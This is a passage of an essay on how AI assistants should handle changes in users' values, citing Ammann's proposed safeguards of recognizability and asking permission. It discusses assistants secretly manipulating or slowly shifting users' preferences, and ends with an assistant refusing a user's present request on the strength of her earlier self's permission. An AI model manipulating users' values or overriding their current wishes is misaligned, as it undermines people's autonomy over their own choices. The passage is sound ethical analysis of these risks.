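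Freezing a person's values wouldn't be neutral either. People keep meeting situations they have never thought about, such as a first child, a new country or a new technology, and have to work out what matters to them there. If Anna could have come to care about different things had she met different people, her earlier values didn't determine her later ones, which counts against the view that the later ones were latent all along. A system that held her to her earlier values would stop her from working out what matters to her in new situations, as people ordinarily do.

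So designers need to know which changes are legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues cite the researcher Nora Ammann on this question. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) asks whether an assistant should preserve existing preferences or encourage legitimate change, and whether anything counts as legitimate change. It discusses two modest safeguards. Users should be able to recognize what the assistant does as something they could have done themselves, and the assistant should ask permission before acting for them in a new way.

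Asking permission is valuable because it rules out secret manipulation. It works less well against slow influence, because earlier changes have already affected the user who receives each new request, much as each slightly less serious Giang approved of the next. And when Alice asks for junk food, her earlier self, who expected the request, has already given the assistant permission to refuse.
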